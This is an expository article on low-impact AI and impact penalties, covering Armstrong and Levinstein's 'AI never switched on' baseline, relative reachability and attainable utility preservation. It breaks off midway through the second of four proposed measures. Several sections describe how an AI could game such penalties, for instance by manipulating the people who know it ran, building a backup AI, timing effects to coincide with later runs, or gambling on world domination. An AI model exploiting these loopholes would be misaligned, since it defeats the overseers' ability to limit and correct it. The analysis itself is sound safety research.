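# Low-impact AI: the 2017 Armstrong–Levinstein proposals and the side-effect penalties that followed

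## Side effects and the parts of an impact penalty

Low-impact AI is an approach to AI safety in which designers try to limit how much an agent changes the world while it carries out its task. They usually use an impact penalty, a term that they subtract from the agent's score and that grows with the agent's effect on its surroundings. The penalty is meant to reduce side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. If the penalty works, an agent with an incomplete or mistaken goal does limited damage, and people have time to notice the mistake and correct it.

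Three proposals have shaped the field. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (dated 2015, released 2017) suggested penalising an AI for making the world differ from one in which it was never switched on. They had very powerful systems in mind and ran no experiments. Two later methods made such penalties computable in small simulated environments. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018) penalised an agent for becoming less able to bring about situations it could otherwise have reached easily. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalised changes in how well an agent could pursue goals other than its own.

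### The vase and the omelette

To explain the problem, Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that has to carry a box from point A to point B. A vase stands on the shortest path and will break if the robot walks into it. Going around it takes slightly longer. If the robot's score depends only on delivering the box quickly, the highest-scoring route goes through the vase.

The example goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which also gave the general reason for the failure. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to any other aspect, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage at the task. Amodei and colleagues expected such disruptions to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They saw no need to avoid a side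 effect that everyone likes, since designers ultimately care about harm to others and side effects are a stand-in for it.

The second example from Krakovna and colleagues is an agent that has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the robot can reach point B without breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a good method should penalise an effect if and only if the agent could have achieved its objective without it.

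These two cases show a weakness of hard constraints, a common tool in earlier safety work. Suppose designers forbid the agent from ever making its starting situation unreachable. This rule protects the vase but also forbids making the omelette, however high the reward. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but find them too inflexible as a general criterion. They preferred a penalty because a high enough reward can outweigh it.

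Turner and colleagues put more stress on what happens after a mistake. They describe a robotic factory assistant with a badly written reward function. The designers can rewrite the function if the robot merely goes to the wrong place, but that won't restore any expensive equipment it breaks on the way. On this view, irreversible side effects are especially bad because they take away the designers' chance to try again.

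### Why a list of forbidden effects does not scale

A designer who worries about the vase can subtract points for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that nobody may be able to name every such disruption in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, describes writing out all such constraints as "labor-intensive and brittle". Krakovna and colleagues thought such penalties might suffice for an agent that works in a narrow range of settings, though they would require a lot of human input and some trial and error.

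The difficulty grows with the power of the system, which was Armstrong and Levinstein's main concern. A weak AI told to "filter spam in this account" will sort messages, but a very powerful one could also satisfy the goal by shutting down the internet. An AI told to "cure this person's cancer" could satisfy that goal by killing the patient, since this also destroys the cancer cells. The designer can add clauses against killing, then imprisonment, then lost happiness or liberty, but each increase in the AI's power makes possible new harms that the existing clauses don't cover.

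In the Arbital article *Low impact*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also objects to the list itself. As a blacklist, it fails as soon as the AI gains the ability to affect something the designers never thought of. Deciding what belongs on it also takes a great deal of knowledge about human values. Yudkowsky hoped that "have fewer side effects" would turn out to be a simpler idea that designers could define compactly or teach with a manageable amount of training.

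He was not sure of it, and his doubt is serious. Suppose someone tells an AI to paint all cars pink. It is fine that the owners will notice the new colour, but if the AI used self-replicating machinery as paint, the machinery may go on replicating, and that is a problem. Both are further consequences of a completed task. If the only difference between them is that people accept one and mind the other, the designer needs a theory of human values after all, and the low-impact approach loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

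Amodei and colleagues had a more practical reason for seeking a general method. Side effects are more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are, so a solution found for one robot might work for another. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Relative reachability and AUP both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn it a high total reward. The program is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, a full description of the environment that includes where the robot is, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (possibly partly by chance), and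 the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. The standard mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive, which is called *discounting*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 by default in their experiments, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about two thirds of its value. At γ = 0.9, it would be worth almost nothing.

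The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the best available policy. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the best policy afterwards. The value of a state is therefore the highest of its Q-values.

The *no-op*, written ∅, is an especially important action for impact penalties. When the agent chooses it, the agent does nothing for one time step. Suppose the robot is two steps from point B, arriving earns a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. If the robot steps towards B now, the reward comes one step later, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it chooses the no-op and then sets off, the reward comes two steps later, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Idling for one step therefore lowers the Q-value for that goal by 0.9. AUP makes this kind of comparison for goals the agent is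 not pursuing.

Doing nothing is not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues point out that if a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping what it is doing may be far from passive.

Q-learning is an algorithm that lets an agent estimate Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the latest action part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. The simplest version stores one estimate in a table for every state-action pair, which is practical only in small environments.

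Armstrong and Levinstein gave their AI a *utility function* instead of using this framework. A utility function scores how the world turns out and need not break that score down into steps. The resulting penalty still has the same structure.

### The common form and its three parts

All three proposals fit one formula:

*total score = task reward − penalty weight × deviation from a baseline*

The notation differs across the table below, and R stands for the penalty in the first row but the reward in the last.

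| Proposal | Total score | Task term | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | $u - \mu R$ | $u$, a utility function | $R$, how far the probable world with the AI on differs from the one with it off |
| Krakovna and colleagues | $r_t - \beta\, d(S_t; S'_t)$ | $r_t$, the reward at step $t$ | $d$, how far the current state $S_t$ falls short of the baseline state $S'_t$ |
| Turner and colleagues | $R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$ | $R(s,a)$, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ | PENALTY, the change in Q-values for other goals; SCALE adjusts for their size |

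The *baseline* is the state or world with which the agent's actual effects are compared. Every impact penalty needs one, because saying that the agent changed something means that things would have gone differently otherwise. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues called a penalty on distance from that state very naive, because it gives the agent a reason to resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. Most later work compares the actual state with one in which the agent did nothing, though researchers disagree about when that inaction should begin.

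The *deviation measure* is the rule that turns the difference between the actual situation and the baseline into a number. That number depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of the room in one description and changes at every instant in another. The distance between states will depend on which description is used.

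The *penalty weight* sets how much the deviation counts against the task. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 12, so without a penalty the robot scores 40 by breaking the vase and 38 by sparing it. If the deviation measure counts 1 for each broken object, any weight above 2 makes the detour the better choice. Now suppose the omelette is also worth 50 points and requires two eggs. The penalty for cooking is twice the weight, so the agent will cook at any weight below 25 and do nothing at any weight above that. Any weight between 2 and 25 therefore leads the robot to spare the vase and the agent to make the omelette.

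In this example, breaking an egg carries the same penalty as breaking a vase, so only the balance between penalty and reward distinguishes necessary from unnecessary breakage. The criterion that Krakovna and colleagues drew from the two cases therefore holds only if the penalty is weighted correctly. A designer who does not know in advance what the agent might break cannot calculate the range of suitable weights as easily as one can here.

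Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the task term $u$ to be bounded, with a score near the maximum that is not too hard to reach, and the penalty to have no upper limit. Otherwise the AI could accept an enormous impact in exchange for an even larger gain in $u$. Armstrong illustrated the idea in an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), with an AI whose utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat, so that making more paperclips gains it nothing to offset the penalty for more impact.

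Krakovna and colleagues separated the baseline from the deviation measure and argued that designers can choose each independently. They thought earlier methods had combined them badly. One such combination rewards an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then gives it a reason to put the vase back. Turner and colleagues used the same division to explain their own choices. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) divide the problem slightly differently, into a baseline, an impact measure and a world model, which the agent uses to predict what its actions will do. They include a world model because small actions have large and unforeseeable consequences through chaotic systems such as the weather, and a penalty can sensibly cover only the consequences the agent can predict.

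### From forum posts to published methods

Armstrong developed the idea in public. In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, he asked readers for mathematical tools to make "reduced impact" precise. Yudkowsky objected that a huge penalty over the whole world was a recipe for an AI that exerts a great deal of power to keep the penalty down. Armstrong wrote further posts in 2013 and 2015, and a section of his paper with Levinstein takes its title from one of them, "High impact from low impact" (April 2015). Both men worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and Armstrong was also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

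Their paper is dated 2015 on its title page, but Armstrong (2017) announced it on the AI Alignment Forum on 23 May 2017, as a write-up of the ideas about reduced impact, and it reached the preprint server arXiv the same month. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out between those dates, in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. It shifted the subject from superintelligence to machine-learning systems that researchers could experiment on, and discussed an "impact regularizer", another name for an impact penalty, as one of several approaches to side effects.

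Krakovna, Orseau, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, all at DeepMind, released the first relative reachability paper in June 2018. Later that year Alexander Turner introduced AUP in a long forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He had nearly concluded that impact had no simple core before deciding that the problem was thinking about "effects on the world" at all. He argued that people might intuitively define a bad impact as a decrease in their ability to achieve their goals, so impact in general is a change in that ability. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (both at Oregon State University) and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (UC Berkeley) posted the paper version in February 2019. It appeared in 2020 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, under the longer title *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

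The DeepMind group revised its paper in March 2019 and renamed it *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The new title refers to a baseline that restarts at every time step, which Turner's method also uses. Researchers still work with the formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP and its weight λ but adjusts the weight while the system is running, whereas Turner and colleagues fixed it beforehand.

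## The world in which the AI is never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein built their proposal on one equation:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

The AI maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where the utility function $u$ describes its task, such as filtering spam, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that separating the task from the penalty would make the AI easier to understand, since $u$ can stay simple and the purpose of the second term is plain.

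An example shows why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an upper limit on $u$. Suppose an AI makes paperclips and the penalty weight $\mu$ is 1. A modest plan yields 1,000 paperclips at an impact of 2, while seizing the world's factories yields a billion at an impact of 10,000. If $u$ counts every paperclip, the modest plan scores 998 and the seizure scores 999,990,000. Raising $\mu$ only increases the number of paperclips needed for the seizure to score higher. If $u$ stops rising at 1,000, the modest plan still scores 998 but the seizure scores −9,000. The limit should also be fairly easy to approach, because otherwise the AI could keep increasing $u$ through further effort and the penalty would have to outweigh each gain.

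An unlimited $R$ matters for a similar reason. If the penalty stopped growing at some level, an AI that had reached that level could do further damage without a larger penalty. One of the measures that Armstrong and Levinstein later propose has this defect, since it is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. With that measure, $\mu$ has to be larger than the whole range of $u$ to guarantee that no gain at the task outweighs the maximum penalty.

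### A signal through a noisy wire

The penalty needs a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never successfully starts. They assumed that an AI which never runs has very little impact. To make this baseline precise, they had the "on" signal travel along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ ("not $X$") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Armstrong had used a similar setup in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where one AI writes the source code for another and a random event either passes the code on or erases it.

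The signal must have some chance of failing because of how conditional probability works. The probability of an event $A$ given $\neg X$ is

$$P(A \mid \neg X) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

If the AI were certain to start, the denominator would be zero and the baseline would be undefined. But the chance of failure can be as small as the designers like. Suppose rain is 30% likely whether or not the signal gets through. If the gas blocks one signal in ten, the fraction is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3. If it blocks one in a million, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the fraction is still 0.3. The designers, who want to use the AI, can therefore make $X$ almost certain.

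A "world" here is a complete history, including the future. $P(\text{world} \mid X)$ is the probability of a given history if the AI runs, and $P(\text{world} \mid \neg X)$ is its probability if the AI doesn't. The AI estimates both from its own model, so nobody has to observe the world in which it stayed off. Suppose the internet has a 0.1% chance of failing next year without the AI. If the AI only sorts messages, that chance barely changes. If it plans to stop spam by shutting down the internet, the chance given $X$ rises to nearly 100%, and a penalty on the difference will be large.

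This baseline includes everything that would have happened anyway, such as storms and new inventions, so the AI has no reason to keep the world as it found it. But the AI can't compare complete histories one by one, because any history that contains the running AI has zero probability given $\neg X$. A penalty therefore has to group similar histories together or compare the two distributions in some other way.

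### Evidence and cause

Armstrong and Levinstein used conditional probability for simplicity, but noted that a causal counterfactual might better measure the causal consequences of $X$. Conditional probability describes what someone should expect after learning that the gas blocked the signal, while a causal counterfactual describes what would happen if someone intervened to block the signal and left everything else alone.

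The two can differ if something else also affects the gas. Suppose an earth tremor strikes on one day in 1,000, and the gas blocks one signal in a million on calm days but one in a thousand on tremor days. Blocked signals are then about equally likely to come from either kind of day, so the probability of a tremor is about one half given $\neg X$, but about one in 1,000 given $X$. The AI would find a large difference between the two worlds before it had done anything, because damaged buildings are much more common in the baseline. It could lower its penalty by damaging buildings. The causal reading avoids this problem because blocking a signal doesn't cause tremors, so their probability is the same in both worlds.

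The two readings agree if whatever blocks the signal is unconnected to anything else important. A good source of noise comes close, but complete independence is hard to guarantee. A blocked signal is always some evidence that the device fails more often than its designers believed, and perhaps that they misunderstood the physics behind it.

Causal counterfactuals also have problems. Armstrong later compared the two approaches in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, using the example of a juror whom the judge tells to assume that the defendant took no part in a brawl. On the causal approach, the juror cuts the defendant's participation off from its causes and sets it to "false". But the juror still remembers a journalist mentioning the brawl and the judge reacting. The best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy against the defendant, which would suggest that the defendant is innocent.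 Ordinary conditioning has the same problem, and it also keeps the links between participation and its causes. If the defendant has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part, the juror then needs an odd explanation for the tattoo too. The causal approach avoids this second problem only if the juror's model treats gang membership as a cause of taking part. If the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, taking part is instead a cause of membership, and the problem remains.

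An AI could make the juror's mistake by assuming that it is off while keeping observations it made while running. In an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong avoided this by combining both $X$ and $\neg X$ only with knowledge from before the AI started. He also barred the AI from reasoning from the fact that it exists. Naiff and Goel describe the difficulty more generally. Because the AI is in fact on, this baseline requires counterfactual reasoning about the past, whereas a baseline that begins at the present moment needs only causal reasoning about the future.

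Another gap is that $\neg X$ rules out only one way of starting the AI. If a sensible message still came out of the machine, the most likely explanation might be that a cosmic ray had switched the AI on. Armstrong credited Daniel Dewey with pointing this out, and responded by specifying that random noise had produced the message in the baseline.

### A box that hides the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein put their AI in a box to stop people from seeing whether it was running, whereas researchers who propose "boxing" an AI usually mean sealing it off so that it can't affect the outside world.

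Without the box, the AI would have an impact before it made any decision. If reporters watched a powerful AI start up, people would write about it, invest in similar systems and perhaps build rivals. None of this would happen in the baseline, and the AI could not prevent it by behaving well. It might instead lower its penalty by interfering with the people who knew. Arbital gives the example of an AI that edits its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had done nothing. If nobody outside can tell whether the AI is on, it has much less to cover up, and any visible difference comes from its decisions.

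The post *Reduced impact AI* describes the arrangement as privacy. The AI can move about and has enough tools to do whatever it wants. After an hour, a process overwrites its mind and the room gets "a vigorous shake", so an AI that has kept to itself leaves no evidence of having run. When a reader asked how this was better than ordinary boxing, Armstrong conceded that there was little difference for the moment. He called his version an epistemic box, meaning that it limits knowledge rather than movement. Another reader saw an advantage as the AI becomes more capable. Greater intelligence helps an AI escape from an ordinary box, but under this arrangement the AI would use it to keep its impact low, which is part of its goal.

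The box stops working once people learn that the AI has run, and they may learn this from a useful result alone. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong set aside the long-term social effects of the first successful low-impact AI. He suggested that designers might commit to a million separate runs so that each one mattered less. He expected the problem to fade once such systems were in general use, which would make it worst for the earliest runs.

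### If the designers try again

A blocked signal is supposed to leave a world without the AI. In practice the designers would notice that nothing had happened, suspect a fault and press the button again. Armstrong and Levinstein admit this in a footnote. They also expect that people who had thought a failure almost impossible would start to doubt their probability estimates.

If the designers try again the next morning and the AI starts, the baseline becomes a world in which it starts a day late, so the comparison measures the effect of a day's delay. If the AI would take over the world on either date, the two futures may look much the same ten years later, and taking over would then incur almost no penalty.

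Even if a second attempt is likely but not certain, most of the penalty disappears. Suppose a drastic outcome has a 90% chance if the AI runs and a 10% chance if no AI ever runs, a difference of 0.8. If the designers have a 95% chance of trying again after a blocked signal, and the second run follows the same plan as the first, the chance of the outcome given $\neg X$ becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The difference falls to 0.04, a twentieth of its original size. With a penalty weight of 2, the AI loses 0.08 instead of the 1.6 the designers expected.

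Arbital describes a more general version, "the problem of the backup AGI", and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Two AIs share a task, and each will do all of it if the other does nothing. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so both count themselves as low-impact even though together they change a great deal. An AI might build such a backup for itself.

This baseline can be a poor one if the designers would otherwise switch on a different AI. If that AI is unsafe, the baseline is a damaged world, and the penalty gives the first AI a reason to cause similar damage. If it is safe and equally capable, the designers could have used it from the start. The baseline makes more sense if the alternative is a safe but weaker system, or no AI at all.

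Other AIs are a problem only if they run because the first one failed. Armstrong pointed out in the comments on *Reduced impact AI* that an independent second AI will run whether or not the first one does, so it belongs in both of the worlds being compared.

Armstrong and Levinstein's footnote refers to two of Armstrong's forum posts for possible remedies. The first, *Humans get different counterfactuals* (March 2015), adds another stage to the wire. The signal must first pass an event $Y$, which lets it through 99% of the time, and then the original event $X$, which fails with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. The designers can't tell which stage blocked the signal, but the AI can. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, about 9,999 of every 10,000 blocked signals stop at the first stage. People who see a failure will therefore assume that a one-in-a-hundred event has occurred, and will have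 no reason to doubt their whole picture of the world. Because such a failure is reasonably likely, they will also have planned for it, for example by committing not to try again at once or by arranging some form of insurance.

The AI still uses $\neg X$ as its baseline, but people in that world behave calmly and according to plan, which deals well with the surprise. Repeated attempts remain a problem, because the designers must keep their commitment for long enough. If they wait three months before trying again, an AI could arrange for its main effects to arrive in the fourth month, when a later copy would have produced the same effects in the baseline. A permanent commitment would avoid this, but the designers would have to accept a 1% chance of never using the AI they had built.

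The second post, *Acausal trade barriers* (also March 2015), was about acausal trade, in which agents that have no contact cooperate because each expects the other to reason in the same way. In Armstrong's example, one AI values paperclips and the other values staples. Each can make one of its own item or ten of the other's. Since they reason alike, both do better by making ten for each other.

Armstrong broke this arrangement by replacing the paperclip AI's utility $p$ with $p' = p - E(p \mid \neg X)$, which subtracts the utility expected if that AI had never started. The staple AI can't detect whether the paperclip AI exists, so it would make the ten paperclips anyway. Cooperation now gives the paperclip AI a utility of 10 − 10 = 0, while making its own paperclip gives it 1 − 0 = 1. Making the same change to the staple AI's utility leads both to stop cooperating.

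Armstrong and Levinstein thought designers could adapt this method to stop the AI from taking later attempts into account, but they did not work out how. One possibility is to subtract $E(u \mid \neg X)$ from the task term. In the example above, if the task gets done only when the AI runs, now or at the second attempt, the subtraction reduces the task term to a twentieth of its size. The penalty had already shrunk by the same factor, so this restores the balance the designers intended. It works only if the AI assumes the second run will copy its choice, and if the delay makes no difference. If a second attempt is certain, both terms fall to zero and the AI has no basis for choosing.

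Armstrong also wrote that he was still quite confused by acausal trade. A commenter warned that an AI that counts only its own contribution might replace other producers with its own subagents to claim credit for their output. Neither post fully solves the problem of repeated attempts.

Armstrong and Levinstein used the same kind of repair elsewhere in their paper. They worried that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact, so they proposed making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output. They called this a patch, and warned that repeated patching ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

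### The close election

The two worlds would differ physically even if the wire were perfectly isolated. Whether the signal passes or stops, some particles end up in different places, and these differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein called this the fundamental challenge of the approach, because everything literally has an impact. Some differences don't matter, such as the US president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, but others become important through chaotic processes.

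In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Comparing actual outcomes would classify making breakfast as a high-impact act, because it changed who governs. They thought this was wrong, because many minor events could have swung an election that close.

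Armstrong and Levinstein compared probabilities estimated in advance, given that the AI is switched on ($X$) and given that it never is ($\neg X$). Before breakfast, the AI might give Alice a 50% chance of winning an election whether it serves apricots, serves biscuits or never runs. The difference is zero, even though the breakfast turns out to decide the result. If the AI planned to tamper with the vote count, Alice's chance would rise to perhaps 99% given $X$ and stay at 50% given $\neg X$, and the penalty would reflect that difference.

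*The mathematics of reduced impact* recommends estimating an outcome's probability separately for the world where the AI is switched on and the world where it never is, then subtracting. Suppose the AI expects a hurricane to hit one of a hundred stretches of coast, and expects its own activity to move the hurricane to a different stretch, but can't predict which. Each stretch has a 1% chance of being hit in both worlds, so every difference is zero. If the AI instead estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, it would count the hurricane's move as a large impact.

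This also answers a worry about chaos raised on Arbital. If an AI disturbs the whole atmosphere whatever it does, a badly designed penalty may give it no reason to avoid deliberately steering a storm. When the comparison is made in advance, steering a hurricane towards one coast counts as an impact because it raises that coast's chance of being hit from 1% to something much higher.

As another objection to counting only foreseeable effects, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be acceptable to release poison into the environment as long as nobody knew who would be hurt. That depends on which events the penalty covers. A penalty that includes total deaths will count the poison, which may hardly change any one person's chance of dying but greatly raises the chance that a thousand more people die than usual.

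The comparison also depends on how much the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein saw limited predictive ability as an advantage, since an AI that can't predict an event will tend to give it similar probabilities in both worlds. This helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. A more capable AI might foresee what the apricots would do to the vote, and the same breakfast would carry a large penalty. Commenters on the 2012 post argued over a similar case, in which a sneeze affects a hurricane. One replied that a single event's influence on the forecast falls exponentially with the number of other factors the AI knows less than almost perfectly.

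Because the AI calculates the penalty from its own estimates, the penalty also depends on how it makes them. Armstrong and Levinstein considered what would happen if the AI modified the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should try to preserve that commitment in its future versions. If the designers had defined $R$ carelessly, a change in how the AI processed its inputs might be enough to change what the penalty measured.

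## Four ways to measure the difference the AI makes

Once an AI has estimated how the world will probably go with it switched on and with it switched off, it needs a rule for turning the difference into a number. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed four such rules for the penalty $R$. They did not choose among the four or report experiments with any of them.

### Twenty billion questions

The first rule sorts all possible worlds into groups, or *cells*, and treats the worlds in one cell as equivalent. Armstrong and Levinstein call this coarse-graining. The designers pick a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if the rounded value of every variable is the same in both. A single cell can hold histories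 with the AI running and histories without it, so its probability can be above zero whether or not the AI runs.

If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where, as before, $X$ means that the AI starts and $\neg X$ that it stays off. The AI estimates the probability of each cell in both cases, and $R$ is the largest gap it finds. Mathematicians call this a maximum norm.

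A small example uses one variable, the world's grain harvest ten years from now, with three possible values. A modest AI shifts their probabilities slightly, while a dominating AI covers most farmland with factories.

| Harvest | AI off | Modest AI | Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| **Largest gap from "AI off" ($R$)** | 0 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

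The modest AI gets a penalty of 0.02 and the dominating one 0.70, as the designers want. But an AI could take over the world without affecting the harvest. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted millions or even billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had already suggested using the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries.

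Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cells, so 30 variables give more than a billion cells, and a few hundred give more cells than there are particles in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein expected each new variable to make it harder for an AI to find a harmful plan that the penalty misses, because the plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. They conceded that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

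The variables don't need precise definitions. The designers can define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In worlds without a stock exchange, the wire carries noise or nothing, but its signal still sorts worlds into cells. Nobody has to read the wire, since the AI only estimates what it would carry. The list is therefore much easier to write than a list of things people value, where a badly defined term could be disastrous.

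A variable is unsuitable if it depends too directly on whether the AI is running. The AI's own electricity consumption, for example, will differ between the two cases. The whole county's consumption may be acceptable if the AI's share is too small to stand out from normal fluctuations.

The maximum norm works badly with so many cells. Suppose the designers choose 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each with an even chance. Every cell then has a probability of about one in a billion. One of the variables is whether the Amazon rainforest survives the century, and the AI makes its destruction certain. Half of the cells drop to zero and the other half double to about two in a billion. Every cell changes by only about one in a billion, so that is the value of $R$, even though the AI has destroyed the rainforest.

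Adding variables makes this worse, because a 31st independent variable halves the penalty for the same destruction. Even if the AI fixed 20 of the original 30 variables, the other ten would still spread the probability over 1,024 cells, and $R$ would be below 0.001. The penalty becomes large only when the AI makes one complete combination of values likely, and an AI can control most of what people care about while leaving many other things unpredictable. The designers could raise the penalty weight $\mu$ to compensate, but they would have to raise it again each time they added a variable.

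Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work but don't specify any. One option is to add up the gaps, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* did. In the rainforest case, a billion gaps of one in a billion add up to 1, half of the highest possible total. For the harvest, the totals are 0.04 for the modest AI and 1.40 for the dominating one. Squaring the gaps, adding them and taking the square root is a milder change, but it is not enough, because the rainforest's destruction still gives a penalty of only about 0.00003.

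The designers could also compare one variable at a time and take the largest gap. The chance that the rainforest disappears goes from 50% to 100%, so the penalty is 0.5 however many other variables are on the list. This measure is close to what Armstrong and Levinstein seem to have wanted from a long list of constraints. But it would miss changes in how variables are connected. If two independent events each had a 50% chance and the AI made them always happen together, each would still have a 50% chance and the penalty would be zero.

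Adding up all the gaps has the opposite weakness to the maximum norm. If even one variable reveals for certain whether the AI ran, no cell is possible in both cases, and the total is 2 whatever the AI does. The same thing can happen if the AI becomes good enough at prediction to trace the chaotic effects of everything it does. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky warned that a penalty has no influence on which action the AI chooses if every action incurs the maximum. He thought an AI with a simple picture of cause and effect might behave well throughout its training, then learn that all its actions affect everything when it was already too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

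Armstrong's 2013 follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, describes better prediction as a safety feature. As in the 2012 post, one AI writes the code for another. If the first AI can predict more than its designers expected, it finds a higher $R$ for any code that does something, and so becomes more likely to leave the file empty. An empty file makes the two cases identical, so its penalty is exactly zero. Yudkowsky's conclusion differs from Armstrong's because he was considering an AI whose inaction also moves electrons about and so has effects. Better prediction makes the AI cautious only if it has some option with almost no penalty.

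This also matters for Yudkowsky's 2012 objection that an AI would exert great power to keep its penalty down, using nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects. Another commenter answered that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, the AI will never accept a penalty above 1, so the penalty only has to be reliably above 1 for massive nanotechnology and below 1 for some useful plan. Under the maximum norm, the designers might need an enormous weight to make the penalty that large. In the rainforest case, $\mu$ would have to be about a billion.

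A different objection, from a commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, is that the AI may calculate a low $R$ for a plan with a small probability of a huge impact. This applies to the total as well as the maximum. In the harvest example, an AI that has a 2% chance of becoming the dominating AI and otherwise changes nothing would shift the probabilities to 0.491, 0.295 and 0.214, giving an $R$ of 0.014. The modest AI's $R$ is 0.02, so a gamble on world domination is penalised less than a slight effect on farming. Both versions measure only how much probability moves between cells, regardless of how much anyone cares which cell comes about.

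### The value of knowing that the AI ran

The second rule takes into account what people might care about. If a powerful AI is going to remake the world, the fact that it is running is among the most important things anyone could know about the future, but if its impact is low, that fact should not be more important than many others.

Armstrong struggled in 2012 to define importance. Counting how much information a fact provides does not help. The name of the next US president seems more important than the species of a plant in Armstrong's garden, but someone tracking every atom would need both facts equally. The plant interacts with the particles around it, and within eight minutes a different species would have changed the positions of the atoms in the sun.

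Armstrong and Levinstein's solution was to ask how much a fact changes the expected score on a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions. They also used a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of facts that could be true whether or not the AI runs:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\ \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X) \right|$$

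Here $u'$ is one of the utility functions, $\mathcal{S}$ is a collection of the facts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the AI's expected score. $R$ is the largest change that $X$ makes to the expected score for any function, given any collection of facts.

One function might measure the share of today's forests still standing in 2100. If the AI expects a share of 0.60 when it is off and 0.59 when it is on, the gap is 0.01. If it plans to clear the forests for factories and the expected share falls to 0.05, the gap is 0.55. The AI has to keep the gap small for every function in the set, but it does not try to maximise any of them. AUP also uses many goals, but it measures how well the agent could pursue them, not how well the world is likely to satisfy them.

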